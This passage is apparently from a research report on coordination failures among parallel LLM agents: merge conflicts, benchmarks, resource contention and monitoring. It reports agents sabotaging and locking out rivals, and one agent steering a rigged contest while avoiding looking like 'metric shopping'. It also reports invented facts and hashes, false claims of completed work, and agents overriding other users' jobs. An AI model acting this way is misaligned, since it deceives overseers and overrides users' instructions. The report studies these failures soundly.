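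Tests can detect errors of meaning, but only in situations that someone thought to test. A test would have to combine A's cache with B's bulk update to expose the cache problem. Neither agent is likely to write that test, because neither knows about the other's change.

A test failure after a merge can also come from a fault that was already in one of the changes. Xia and colleagues count a failure as interference only if a test passes with each agent's change alone and fails with both. At first, they ran each separate change only on its own task's tests, but ran the merged code on both tasks' tests. Some changes broke the other task's tests by themselves, but these failures showed up only after merging, so the merge seemed to have caused them.

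After the researchers corrected this, interference almost disappeared from tasks based on real project history. They had agents separately redo 417 pairs of past Django changes, with each pair starting from a common point, and only one of 834 runs showed interference. On tasks they built to cause interference, GPT-5.5 wrote code that failed after merging in 105 of 108 runs. In those tasks, while the agent was writing code that used a Django function, a scripted change renamed the function, added a required argument or changed the type of its result.

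Neither figure measures how often semantic conflicts occur in practice. Xia and colleagues suggest that developers had made the historical changes compatible before accepting them. The researchers also kept only pairs whose human versions merged without textual conflicts, which ruled out about 36 per cent of the candidates in one batch.

A merge queue tests each change on top of the main version and all the changes ahead of it in line. Without one, A and B can each pass their tests against the same old main version, then break it once both are merged. With a queue, if A's rename goes first, the tests for B's invoices run on code that already has the new name. They fail, and B has to correct the call before its work can merge. The broken call never enters the main version, provided that a test covers it.

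Testing takes time when many agents submit work. In an Anthropic experiment described below, 80 agents opened 980 requests to merge changes within 12 hours, or one every 44 seconds on average. A queue that tested them one at a time would keep up only if the whole test suite ran in less than 44 seconds. It could test ten changes together, but if each has an independent 5 per cent chance of failing, all ten pass only about 60 per cent of the time (0.95¹⁰). After a failure, the queue has to find out which change caused it.

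### Telling agents what will change

Giving each agent its own files prevents textual conflicts, but A and B already edited different files in the rename example. B lacked information about A's change. *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (Muku, 2026) tested how specific that information has to be. One agent renamed an invoice field from `amount`, in dollars, to `amountCents`, in whole cents, while another wrote code to add up invoices. The second agent received either no information, a warning that a teammate might be editing the file, or a plan that described the exact change, assigned the files and made sure the renamed field was merged first.

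| Model | No information | Vague warning | Plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 of 15 correct | 0 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| GPT-5-Codex | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

The zeros without information are unsurprising, since even a very strong model can't guess a name it has never seen. The vague warning's complete failure to help is more informative. Muku points out that the plan changed several things at once, so the experiment can't show which one mattered. The description of the change probably mattered most. When Xia and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 a short message describing the other change, without assigning files, the message rescued 89 of the 108 runs.

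In both experiments, the researchers knew the change in advance and wrote an accurate description of it. Agents in ordinary use have to describe their own plans, and may not decide to rename something until halfway through a task.

### CooperBench

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 652 tasks from 12 open source libraries in which agents coordinate for themselves. In each task, two agents add different features to the same project. They work in separate copies and can message each other at any time. The evaluation then merges their changes, and the pair succeeds only if the result passes all the tests for both features. For comparison, a single agent implements both features.

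Averaged over five models, pairs succeeded about 30 per cent less often than single agents. Pairs of GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents succeeded in about 25 per cent of tasks, roughly half the rate of a single agent. The researchers wrote a joint solution for each set of features, so the features were always compatible. But they chose features that affect overlapping code, and their separate solutions conflicted in 77 per cent of tasks. The result therefore applies to closely connected work, not to parallel programming in general.

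The scoring is also stricter than most teams would be. A small model resolves trivial conflicts, such as formatting differences, but the pair fails if any conflict remains. Nobody can repair the merged code, although a colleague normally would.

Agents spent up to a fifth of their steps messaging each other, which significantly reduced merge conflicts for four of the five models but didn't significantly improve success for any of them. Khatua and colleagues explain this by distinguishing spatial coordination (agreeing on who edits which lines) from semantic coordination (making sure the results fit together). Agents that started by sharing a plan had conflicts in 29 per cent of runs, compared with 52 per cent for those that didn't, and successful pairs mentioned more line numbers and file names. But in one case, two agents divided the lines correctly and never discussed which parameter values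 their code should use.

Some agents also failed to do what they had promised. One said it would add a check at particular lines and later reported adding it, but the check was missing from the merged code. Its partner worked in a separate copy, so it couldn't verify the claim. Khatua and colleagues recommend that agents make commitments their partners can verify, such as by pasting the exact function signature into the message.

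### Declared intentions and newer models

In *Claim Plane*, Nikolaev (2026) tested a more formal kind of promise on 30 CooperBench pairs, half of them labelled conflicting. Before any coding, DeepSeek V4 Pro listed the parts of the project that each feature would change. Software then decided whether two agents could work at the same time. DeepSeek V4 Flash, a smaller model, wrote the code, with three runs for each pair and policy.

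| Policy | Both features worked | Ran one after the other |
|---|---|---|
| Always in parallel | 23.3% | 0% |
| Always in sequence | 50.0% | 100% |
| Cautious declarations | 50.0% | 96.7% |
| Selective declarations | 22.2% | 40.0% |

The cautious policy reserved everything an agent might need to change. It matched the success rate of working in sequence because it nearly always made the agents work in sequence, including in 42 of the 45 runs labelled as conflict-free. The selective policy reserved only the changes an agent was sure to make and stopped any agent that made an undeclared edit. This happened in 46 of 90 runs, and in 45 of those the agent had declared the right file but not the right part of it. The planner could predict which files would change, but file-level predictions were too coarse to separate safe pairs from unsafe ones, and its predictions about regions within a file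 weren't accurate enough.

These runs are also the closest available comparison for newer models on CooperBench. Working in parallel succeeded about half as often as working in sequence, much as it had with GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The sample is small, though, and a stronger model than V4 Flash might do better.

Nikolaev's figures also suggest that clean merges hid some of the problems. Of the 45 parallel runs on conflicting pairs, only 15 combined, and both features worked in only 3 of those. When the agents worked in sequence, 43 runs combined, and both features worked in 27 of them. Parallel and sequential runs had the same success rate on the conflict-free pairs, so coding ability alone doesn't explain the difference.

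### CAID

No agent in CooperBench repairs a failed merge. *Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents* (Geng and Neubig, 2026) describes a system called CAID in which agents do. A manager agent works out which parts of a project depend on others and assigns tasks in that order. Each engineer agent works in a Git worktree, a separate working copy, and runs the relevant tests before submitting. If its changes conflict with the main version, the same engineer fetches the latest version and resolves the conflict.

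The experiment compared CAID with a single agent and with a team that shared one workspace, where only the manager's instructions kept the engineers' work separate. All agents used Claude Sonnet 4.5.

| Set-up | PaperBench | Commit0-Lite |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 57.2% | 53.1% |
| Team in one workspace | 55.5% | 56.1% |
| CAID, with separate worktrees | 63.3% | 59.1% |

PaperBench asks agents to write code that reproduces a research paper, and GPT-5 mini graded the code without anyone running the full experiments. Commit0-Lite uses software tests. Separate worktrees did best on both benchmarks, but the shared workspace did worse than a single agent only on PaperBench. Geng and Neubig attribute the PaperBench result to the lack of a clear file structure in its tasks, which makes it harder for a manager to divide the work.

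CAID's headline gains of 25.6 and 14.7 percentage points both come from MiniMax 2.5, the weakest of three models when working alone. With Claude, the gains were about 6 points on each benchmark. CAID also took longer than a single Claude agent on both benchmarks, and it doubled the cost on PaperBench and quadrupled it on Commit0-Lite. Results also varied widely with the manager's choices. In two runs on the same library, CAID passed 8.7 and 34.3 per cent of the tests, apparently because the manager assigned a crucial file in only one of them.

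The results were somewhat different in the STORM tests described earlier that used a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. A team with separate copies had a slightly lower average pass rate per library than one agent, and STORM's shared directory did much better than both. Separate copies therefore seem better than a shared workspace that relies on instructions, but not necessarily better than one in which software rejects outdated edits.

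### A language model as the merger

A language model can read both edits and write a version that combines them. But if Git calls the model only for textual conflicts, the model never sees the renamed function, because that merge is clean. To catch semantic conflicts, the model has to review clean merges too, with enough surrounding code to show what each change relies on.

Khan compared merges made by a model with S-Bus's usual method, which rejects an outdated write and lets the agent try again. The test used 45 pairs of conflicting text edits and a small model, GPT-4o mini.

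| | Rejecting and retrying | Merging with a model |
|---|---|---|
| Median time | 2.4 s | 4.4 s |
| Outcome | all 45 retries accepted | two merges of the same pair differed substantially in 67% of cases |

Khan counted two merges as substantially different if they shared less than 60 per cent of the distinct words that appeared in either. This measures repeatability rather than correctness, since differently worded merges can mean the same thing. An accepted retry isn't necessarily good either, so the comparison doesn't show which method gives better text. A current model might also be more consistent.

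If a model merges the same two edits separately for each copy of a document, variation in its output may leave the copies with different versions, which fails the agreement test. One server should make the merge and send the result to all the copies.

### Swarms that build a game

Anthropic studied how much work agents merge when nobody divides it up for them. Swarms of 10 to 80 agents spent 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game that runs in a web browser. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and they all shared a forum and a code repository. To add work to the main version, an agent opened a pull request, which proposes changes for merging.

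The researchers measured the fraction of pull requests that the agents had merged by the end. They also gave each agent a sharing score for how much of the code in its files came from other agents. An agent scores zero if no other agent contributed to its files, and near one if it mostly made small additions to files that others had written.

| Models | Pull requests merged | Code sharing |
|---|---|---|
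| Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 | few in large swarms | agents worked on the same files, but their changes often conflicted |
| Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview | most | very low |
| Sonnet 5 | most | relatively high |

With 80 agents, Sonnet 4.6 opened 876 pull requests and Opus 4.6 opened 980, but both abandoned many after conflicts. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents avoided conflicts by rarely working on each other's files. Only Sonnet 5 agents merged often while also working substantially on each other's files, so models can evidently improve at this. Results varied much more between models than between the three sets of instructions, one of which appointed an agent as chief executive.

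However, a high merge rate doesn't mean that the parts work together. All the swarms produced poor games, with confusing interfaces and steep learning curves. Anthropic blames the models' poor taste in game design, and doesn't report how many faults came from semantic conflicts. Even agents that rarely edit the same files can produce incompatible code, because code in one agent's file can depend on a function in another's.

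### A contact list that never existed

Programmers can test merged code by running it, but a shared record of facts has no such built-in test, and agents may have only one another's records to compare it with. Agents faced this problem in the AI Village, a public experiment in which models from several companies each have their own computer and share a group chat. In spring 2025, four of the models were organising an event to celebrate a story they had written.

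According to AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap*, OpenAI's o3 invented a mailing list of 93 people and told Claude Sonnet 3.7 to look it up. Sonnet misread this as an instruction to create a file and made an empty one with "Mailing-List-Export-93" in its name. All four agents then spent four days trying to recover the contacts, although humans repeatedly told them the list had never existed. Claude Opus 4 tried to rebuild it from its mailbox and ended up with the addresses of the agents and the help desk.

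The list passed the agreement test because the agents' records matched, but it failed the fidelity test. No merge rule could have fixed this. A vote among the agents would have confirmed the list, because all their memories came from the same invention. If four agents check a fact independently and each is wrong one time in ten, all four will be wrong only one time in 10,000, but if three of them copy the fourth, all four will be wrong one time in ten.

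Looking for more evidence inside the system didn't help either. In *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, Kozobarich describes an incident in the Village, possibly the same one, in which agents had invented a document and took a human correction as gaslighting. They cited their logs as evidence, but the logs showed only that they had searched for the document. The agents also regularly condense their memories, and Kozobarich explains that this can preserve a conclusion but drop the doubts about it.

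Concluding that the list doesn't exist is also a non-monotonic step in the sense of the CALM theorem, because finding the list later would overturn the conclusion. There is always another folder to search, so designers need a different rule, such as treating a claim as unsupported until someone finds its source.

### Provenance labels and outside checks

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* uses the contact list to illustrate two remedies. The first is a provenance label, which records who created an item and on what evidence. A label on Sonnet's file would have shown that Sonnet had just created it at o3's request, with no earlier source. The other agents could then have told it apart from a real export of sign-ups.

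Software has to write the parts of the label that it can observe, because an agent may invent them. AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person* reports that o3 supplied hashes for files that didn't exist, though another model wrote its summary, which may contain errors. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file's contents, so a program that tried to recalculate these hashes would have found no files. A claim can still be false when its label and hash are genuine, because the label shows only where the claim came from and the hash shows only that the file hasn't changed.

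The second remedy is to recheck important claims against evidence from outside the shared record. For example, in the same AI Digest timeline, the agents believed two days before the event that nobody had confirmed. Then Opus 4 opened the sign-up form and found eight real responses.

An outside source helps only if agents return to it instead of relying on a summary. Kozobarich reports that in another Village project, a charity politely declined a benefits checker that the agents had built. The agents recorded the reply as support for their tool, and after further rounds they told people that the charity used it to check more than 100 million potential beneficiaries. Rereading the original e-mail would have exposed the error at any stage. Software could require this by attaching the e-mail to the claim and blocking outgoing messages that repeat the claim until a separate check compares the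 two.

Checking every claim constantly would take a lot of work, so it makes sense to check a claim before acting on it, and again when someone in a position to know disputes it. The Village's organisers were in a position to know, but their correction reached the agents as just another message, and the false claim remained in several memories. If each memory entry had linked to its source, software could have found every entry that depended on the claim o3 invented and marked it as withdrawn.

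## Incompatible instructions and overloaded resources

Agents can have accurate records and merge their changes perfectly, and still be unable to do what everyone asked. This can happen in two ways. Instructions are incompatible if no state of the shared system satisfies all of them, as when one program has to be entirely in Rust and also entirely in Go. A resource is overloaded if each request is acceptable but their sum exceeds the capacity C:

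dᵢ ≤ C for every request i, but d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ > C.

More capacity, or sometimes just more time, resolves an overload. Neither helps with incompatible instructions, because someone has to change or withdraw one of them.

### The last task wins

If three agents each have to translate the same program into a different language (Rust, Go or TypeScript) and they take turns, the program ends up in the last agent's language. All six possible orders satisfy serializability, so any of the three languages is an acceptable result under it. If the agents later check their work and redo it, the program never stops changing, like a cluster in which two controllers undo each other's changes.

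The agent that works last can have an advantage even when both agents' tasks can be satisfied. Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, built 85 pairs of coding tasks that clash in the same piece of code, though a single program can satisfy both. When Claude Opus 4.8 agents worked in turn, the second overwrote the first one's work in 23 per cent of hand-offs. When this happened, the first agent's code met its requirement in 37 per cent of runs, compared with 73 per cent without overwriting, while the second agent's success rate hardly changed.

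Showing agents the history of earlier edits doubled the rate of overwriting, from 15 to 30 per cent. Judging by the transcripts, the agents appear to have mistaken the earlier edits for failed attempts at their own task. A history that also recorded which request each edit served might work better, but Mediratta and colleagues didn't test this.

### Three agents migrate one program

Anthropic's experiment with three translations of one program shows what happens when agents with incompatible instructions can keep undoing each other's work. Three instances of the same Claude model each had their own virtual machine. The program, written in Python, ran on a fourth machine, where the agents had administrator access. Anthropic ran 120 episodes of up to four hours for each model and sorted the outcomes into four groups:

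- Force: one agent locked the others out.
- Passivity: all but one agent gave up.
- Truce: all the agents agreed on a way to end the conflict.
- Not settled: the conflict was still going on after four hours.

All the models quickly assumed that the other agents were obstructing them on purpose. They responded with the sabotage described in the first section, and sometimes disguised it. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models mostly settled within two hours, and 98 per cent of Mythos 5 runs ended in a truce. In some of those truces, one agent had locked the others out and later let them back in. Anthropic concludes that more capable models don't necessarily coordinate better and may resort to force sooner.

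These figures don't show how common such conflicts are. The commentary *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026) points out that the researchers supplied both the contradictory tasks and the administrator access, which rarely occur together in normal use. Anthropic says behaviour in a real deployment inspired the experiment, but gives no details.

The agents were individually reasonable when they began their translations. An agent that found its new version gone could reasonably put it back once, since a crash or an automatic restart might have removed it. But when it found a version in another language in its place, it had evidence that someone else with access wanted something different. An instruction to translate a program doesn't include permission to overrule a colleague, so the agent should then have stopped and asked. The agents therefore stopped being reasonable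 when they first knowingly replaced another agent's version, before any sabotage. At least one had the information it needed, since a Mythos Preview agent that considered cutting off the others' access described this as "potentially harmful to real colleagues".

The original mistake was in the instructions, and the agents made it worse by following them so persistently. Anderson warns in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that if training makes agents more overeager, even subtle mistakes could lead to surprising conflicts.

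### Whether a truce is a success

Anthropic's 98 per cent figure covers two kinds of truce. In one, the agents removed their harmful code, explained the conflict in commit messages or files, and asked for a human to intervene. In the other, which occurred in several Mythos 5 episodes, they held a contest to see which language produced the fastest program. The Rust agent expected Rust to win such a contest, and reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". The Go and TypeScript agents lost and gave up on what their users had asked for.

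No outcome could have satisfied all three users, so a truce isn't a failure just because two of them are disappointed. It matters who made the choice. Asking a human leaves the choice with the people who gave the instructions. The contest took it away from them and used a criterion that an interested party had proposed and none of them had chosen. It therefore fails the fidelity test, although it passes the settling test because the fighting stopped.

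### 2.4 million requests for 117 jobs

In another Anthropic experiment, agents that couldn't communicate had to get jobs through a system with limited bandwidth. They soon started programs that submitted requests 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million job requests and accepted 117.

An agent can get a larger share of a system's capacity by sending more requests. Suppose ten agents each send one request a second and the system picks requests at random. Each agent gets a tenth of the capacity. If one agent sends 30 a second, its share rises to 30/39, or 77 per cent. If all ten do this, each gets a tenth again, but the system has to handle 300 requests a second instead of ten. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) mentions a similar case outside the laboratory, in which AI crawlers competing to download training data from small code-hosting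 sites accidentally took some of them down.

### Similar agents make similar choices

Agents built on the same model often make the same choices, which makes collisions more likely. When 30 such agents started work on a game at the same moment, 18 of them gave their code branch the same name, so at least 153 of the 435 possible pairs (35 per cent) collided. Agents choosing at random would collide that often only if they had about three names to choose from.

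Similar choices can also overload a resource. Suppose four agents share a machine that can serve two of them at a time. If each independently requests it half the time, three or more will request it in about 31 per cent of rounds. If they always make the same choice, the machine is overloaded in half the rounds and idle in the other half.

Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, tested groups of three or four agents on this kind of problem. Smaller models overloaded the resource in 54 per cent of rounds and larger ones in 72.5 per cent, though the models were old and the comparison wasn't fully controlled. Correlation between the agents' requests can't fully explain the larger models' rate. If four agents made an average of two requests per round in total, three or more requests could coincide in at most two-thirds of rounds, so the larger models must also have made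 too many requests.

Agents that receive identical information need a source of randomness to choose differently, and *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination* (2026) reports a proof that without one they can't achieve the best result in games that require different choices. Language models are partly random, but Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents*, found that this isn't enough. In their experiment, groups of four agents had to decide without communicating whether to take part in an activity, and ideally a third of the agents would. GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash tended to read an identifier in the prompt as a number and take part if it fell in the lowest third of the possible range.

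This works like a lottery when each agent has a different random identifier. When all four agents had the same identifier, 91 per cent of the GPT groups and 88 per cent of the Gemini groups were unanimous, compared with about 20 per cent expected from independent choices. Telling the agents to choose randomly and independently reduced these rates only to 61 and 69 per cent. But when software gave each agent its own random number, both models used it correctly every time. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) similarly found that models closely follow prescribed probabilities if they have a tool that generates random numbers.

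Stronger models may be better at choosing differently from their copies. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had two copies of a model play games without communicating. In games that rewarded different choices, several small open models did nearly as badly as possible, while Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna did much better.

Mixing models is a less dependable remedy than it seems. In an exploratory comparison by Ezaki and colleagues, GPT-6 Sol and the Gemini models gave the same answer to the same identifier in more than 90 per cent of cases. *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026) recommends identical models when a resource is scarce. But its best-performing "identical" population was a calculation in which each agent independently chose at random with the right odds. The result therefore supports randomisation more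 than using the same model.

### Five agents and five forks

Agents can also block each other when each needs several resources at once. *DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) tests this with a puzzle by Edsger Dijkstra. Five philosophers sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs both adjacent forks to eat. If they all pick up the fork on their left, every fork is taken and nobody can eat.

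When the agents acted simultaneously without communicating, the share of runs that deadlocked ranged from 25 per cent with GPT-5.2 to 90 per cent with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Agents that acted at random deadlocked in 13 per cent of runs, but with only 20 to 30 runs each, GPT-5.2 was not clearly worse than random. A run counts as deadlocked as soon as every fork is taken and no agent has two, even though an agent could still put one down.

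The researchers then changed the rules for Gemini 2.5 Flash:

| Change | Runs that deadlocked | Meals per time step |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 0.15 |
| One round of messages before each action | 86.7% | 0.14 |
| Three rounds of messages | 0% | 0.56 |
| Instruction to wait a turn or two at random | 0% | 0.28 |
| Fixed order for picking up forks | 0% | 0.73 |

With one round of messages, agents can announce plans but can't revise them in response to each other. Three rounds let them revise, but need four to five times as many model calls. The fixed order needs no extra model calls and gave the most meals. Even-numbered agents reach for the right fork first and odd-numbered ones for the left, so two neighbours begin by reaching for the same fork. One of them gets nothing, so the five can't each end up holding one fork. Each rate of zero comes from only 20 runs, so the true rate could be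 as high as 16 per cent. Agents that need both a test server and a database could follow the same principle by always reserving the server first.

### Quotas, random delays and priorities

A quota limits how much each agent can use. In the simple model of the job queue, a limit of one request per second per agent would cut the traffic by a factor of 30 without changing any agent's share. The queue has to enforce the limit, because any single agent gains by exceeding it.

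Random delays spread out requests that would otherwise arrive together. If 30 agents retry after a failure and each picks one of 30 time slots at random, a given agent has a (29/30)²⁹, or about 37 per cent, chance of having its slot to itself. With 300 slots, the chance rises to 91 per cent. Software should generate the random delay instead of leaving the choice to the models, which often choose alike. Delays don't reduce total demand, though, so a permanently overloaded queue keeps growing.

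Equal quotas can be wasteful. In the earlier example, splitting a budget of 100 into four shares of 25 meant that no agent could make a purchase of 30. If all four agents need such a purchase, ranking them by priority lets the first three go ahead and determines which one goes without.

### Separate agents for separate users

*Worse Together* tested how well agents set priorities when each serves a different user. It compares a coordinator, a single agent that serves everyone, with teams in which every user has their own agent and the agents can exchange messages. The 77 scenarios cover four shared resources. In one scenario, four researchers' jobs needed 288 million tokens and the budget was 100 million. These are the results for three of the resources:

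| Shared resource | Measure | Coordinator (Opus 5 / Sonnet 5) | Team (Opus 5 / Sonnet 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token budget | value of finished jobs, as a share of the optimum | 64% / 32% | 30% / 12% |
| Queue for merging code before a release | value of merged changes, as a share of the best plan | 92% / 93% | 81% / 78% |
| Fully booked clinic calendar | urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84% / 74% | 71% / 65% |

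Without messages, teams reached only 7 and 2 per cent of the optimum on the token budget. In the clinic, however, Opus 5 teams did better without messages, perhaps because they could already coordinate through shared patient notes.

Larger teams often failed because hardly any agents acted. With Sonnet 5, 66 per cent of the agents in teams of four did something about the token budget (about 2.6 agents per team), but only 10 per cent did in teams of sixteen (about 1.6). GPT and Qwen agents acted too freely, stopping or shrinking other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher, so a good group result can hide that agents overrode some of the users.

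The fourth resource was a group order or booking, such as a shared food delivery. One user made a specific request, and the coordinator fulfilled it about twice as often as the teams did. The agent that placed the order had nearly always been sent the request, but had it in its context only 47–67 per cent of the time. The researchers reran failed Opus 5 runs with a check, similar to a version check, that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages. With the check, 73 per cent of the reruns succeeded, compared with 46 per cent without it.

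### Who should decide

A lead agent can help with overload if it has a rule for choosing which work to do. In the token-budget scenarios, adding a lead improved results for teams of every size. With four or eight users, teams whose leads ranked jobs by value beat the coordinator, although this may be partly because the leads were told to put the budget where it did the most good, while the coordinator was told only to do its best for everyone. In the hardest merge-queue scenario, adding a lead without guidance lowered the Opus 5 team's result from 65 to 38 per cent, while giving the agents the release manager's order of priorities, with no lead, raised it to 97 per cent. For Sonnet 5, the order alone helped less (67 per cent), but a team whose lead also dropped the lowest-ranked change at the start reached 96 per cent. These tests had only about five runs each, but they suggest that deciding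 what to leave out matters more than appointing a lead.

Agents can also negotiate. *MPAC* (2026) describes a protocol in which agents announce their plans and a coordinator reports any overlap. In its demonstration, two agents wanted to change the same files and agreed that a security fix should go first, which was an easy case because the fix was clearly more urgent. Mediratta and colleagues found that agents read only 21–23 per cent of messages before their first edit. When the agents also knew each other's tasks, runs in which they agreed on an owner for the contested code succeeded more often (61 per cent) than runs in which they didn't (29 per cent). Negotiation can therefore work when a compromise exists, but agents have no authority to give up a user's instruction, although they did so in the language contest.

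Fixed authority avoids negotiation by ranking users or assigning each resource an owner, but models don't apply such rankings reliably. When Zhang, Li and colleagues (*Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents*, 2026) gave frontier models conflicting instructions with up to 12 levels of authority, the models followed the right ones only about 40 per cent of the time. Software should therefore enforce the ranking where it can. Nikolaev distinguishes an integration conflict, which appears once the changes exist, from an authority conflict, in which two agents claim incompatible rights before either has written anything. Software can detect an authority conflict early if agents have to claim those rights before they write.

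Incompatible instructions should go to a human with authority over all the users, because a human arbiter is the only one of the four who can change what the users want. Nobody can rule individually on requests that arrive 30 times a second, but people can set rules for them in advance. In the clinic, the Opus 5 team was instructed to book urgent patients the same day, act on information from any caller and finish the booking before ending the call. These instructions raised the team's success rate from 71 to 95 per cent, above the coordinator's 84 per cent.

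For the three translations, software could have given only one agent at a time permission to replace the program. It would have refused the second agent's request and named the first agent's user before either agent had written any code. The users could then have chosen a language themselves while the Python version kept running.

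## Detecting, attributing and counting these failures

Software can reject a conflicting request only if it detects the conflict. Many of the failures described so far produced no error message, so operators need ways to find them afterwards and work out their cause.

### Logs in which every agent succeeds

An agent's log lists its tool calls, the responses to them and its final report. Every entry can be correct while the shared state is wrong, because the fault lies in how one agent's entries relate to another's. In the canary case, no entry in either agent's log is a mistake by itself. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) argues more generally that checking each component can't replace checking the whole system, because interactions can cause failures that no component shows alone.

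Combining the agents' logs helps only if they contain enough detail. An entry such as "updated the configuration file" doesn't show which version the agent had read or which other files it relied on. To reconstruct a conflict, an operator needs to know which version of each item every agent read or wrote, and the order of those reads and writes across all the agents.

### Monitors for invariants

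An invariant monitor is a program that repeatedly checks the shared state against a list of rules. With a rule that every canary must run the same image as its deployment, the monitor would have raised an alarm as soon as the repair finished. It needs no information about the agents, and it also catches violations unrelated to concurrency.

A monitor that checks the shared state at intervals can't detect violations of a rule that nobody has written down, and it can miss a violation that ends before the next check. If it checks once a minute, it has a one in four chance of catching an outage that lasts 15 seconds.

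A monitor can also raise false alarms if it reads different items at different times. Suppose server A is down and server B is up. An agent starts A and then shuts down B, so at least one is always running. A monitor that reads A's record before the switch and B's record after it will report that both are down. To avoid this, the monitor has to read all the records from a single snapshot, which a database can provide but a collection of separate tools usually can't.

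### Searching a history for cycles

A history checker examines the agents' reads and writes rather than the resulting state. *Elle* (Kingsbury and Alvaro, 2020) describes one that tests whether a database provides its stated isolation level. It builds a graph of dependencies between transactions, as Adya defined them, and looks for cycles that this level forbids.

Building this graph is difficult because users can't see the order in which a database applied their writes. If one transaction sets a record to 1 and another sets it to 2, nothing in the two requests shows which came first. Elle works best when every transaction appends a unique entry to a list, because a later read of the list then shows the whole sequence of writes.

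Suppose the two maintenance agents keep such a list for each server. The first server's list contains a1 ("started") and the second's contains b1 ("started").

1. Agent A reads both lists and appends a2 ("stopped") to the first.
2. Agent B reads both lists, without seeing a2, and appends b2 ("stopped") to the second.
3. A later read returns [a1, a2] and [b1, b2].

The final lists show that each agent missed the other's entry, so each would have to come before the other in a serial order. Elle would report this cycle even if nobody had stated the rule that one server must stay up.

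Finding cycles is fast once the graph exists, but checking an arbitrary history for serializability is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Kingsbury's earlier checker became impractical beyond about a hundred transactions. Kingsbury and Alvaro prove that the anomalies Elle reports are real, but Elle can miss others, for example when a client never learns whether its transaction committed.

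Yang and colleagues suggest using history checkers on agents. Agents usually overwrite files instead of appending unique entries, so the surrounding software would have to keep every version. Elle also leaves out reads that search for everything matching a condition, such as "list all deployments", and the canary anomaly depended on such a read. A designer could get around this by treating the list of deployments as an item in its own right.

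It is harder to determine what an agent relied on. The checker can miss a cycle if the history omits a value that was in the agent's context, but it may report cycles that didn't affect the result if the history includes everything the agent looked at. Like Khan's S-Bus, a history checker can't check whether the result makes sense.

### Replaying the tasks one at a time

An operator can also restore the starting state, run the same tasks one at a time in different orders, and compare the results. If the failure appears in every order, it isn't a concurrency failure, and locks or version checks won't prevent it. The cause may be a missing instruction, incompatible requests or an agent that can't do its task.

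| Failure | Invariant monitor | History checker | Serial replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canary on the bad image | detects it if someone has stated the rule | detects it if the history includes the list of deployments | both orders give the good image |
| Flight booked for the old date | detects it if a rule compares bookings with trip dates | finds no cycle | booking first gives the same wrong state |
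| Both servers down because nobody told the agents to keep one up | detects it | finds no cycle if neither agent read the other's record | both orders fail |

Finding one order of the tasks that gives the observed state is enough to show that the state is serializable. Trying a handful of orders without finding a match is only weak evidence that it isn't, because the number of possible orders grows quickly, from two for two tasks to 120 for five and more than 3.6 million for ten.

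Language models also vary between runs. Suppose an agent fails at its task 30 per cent of the time for reasons unrelated to other agents. If it fails in a concurrent run, a single serial replay will succeed 70 per cent of the time, and that success will make the original failure look like a conflict. The operator therefore has to compare failure rates over many concurrent and serial runs. Telling a 30 per cent failure rate from a 10 per cent one, at the usual 5 per cent significance and 80 per cent power, needs about 60 runs of each kind.

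Some software records a model's responses so that it can reproduce a run exactly. This helps with debugging, but the recorded responses don't show what the agent would have done if events had happened in a different order, because it would have read different values. Replay also needs a safe copy of the system, since each replay would otherwise send the same e-mails or payments again.

Khan used a narrower test that avoids rerunning whole tasks. It gives an agent the same context twice, changing only the value that was out of date, and compares the decisions. In a test where the agent assigned a priority to a problem, the fresh value changed the decision in 150 of 200 cases. In recorded runs, the effect depended on the agent's role:

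| Agent | Stale reads that changed the decision |
|---|---|
| Reviewer assessing a document | 43 of 43 |
| Engineer resolving a ticket | 18 of 33 |
| Editor writing a definition | 0 of 100 |

In every recorded case, the agent had read an item before anyone had written to it. This left the reviewer with nothing to review, but the editor could still write the definition without the missing text. The editor and reviewer worked together, so only 43 of the 143 stale reads in their runs (30 per cent) made a difference. A count of stale reads can therefore greatly overstate the damage.

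### What MAST counted

The best-known attempt to count failures in teams of agents is MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy. Cemri, Pan and colleagues released it in March 2025 in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* and revised it that October. Their dataset contains 1,642 traces (records of complete runs) from seven frameworks, including the programming teams ChatDev and MetaGPT.

Human experts developed the categories by studying 150 traces, without starting from a fixed list. They reached a kappa of 0.88, a measure of agreement on which 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. A language model then labelled the full dataset, after a comparison with human labels gave a kappa of 0.77. The result has fourteen failure modes in three categories:

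| Category | Share of failures | Failure modes |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44.2% | repeating steps (15.7%), not knowing when to stop (12.4%), disobeying the task specification (11.8%), losing conversation history (2.8%), disobeying the assigned role (1.5%) |
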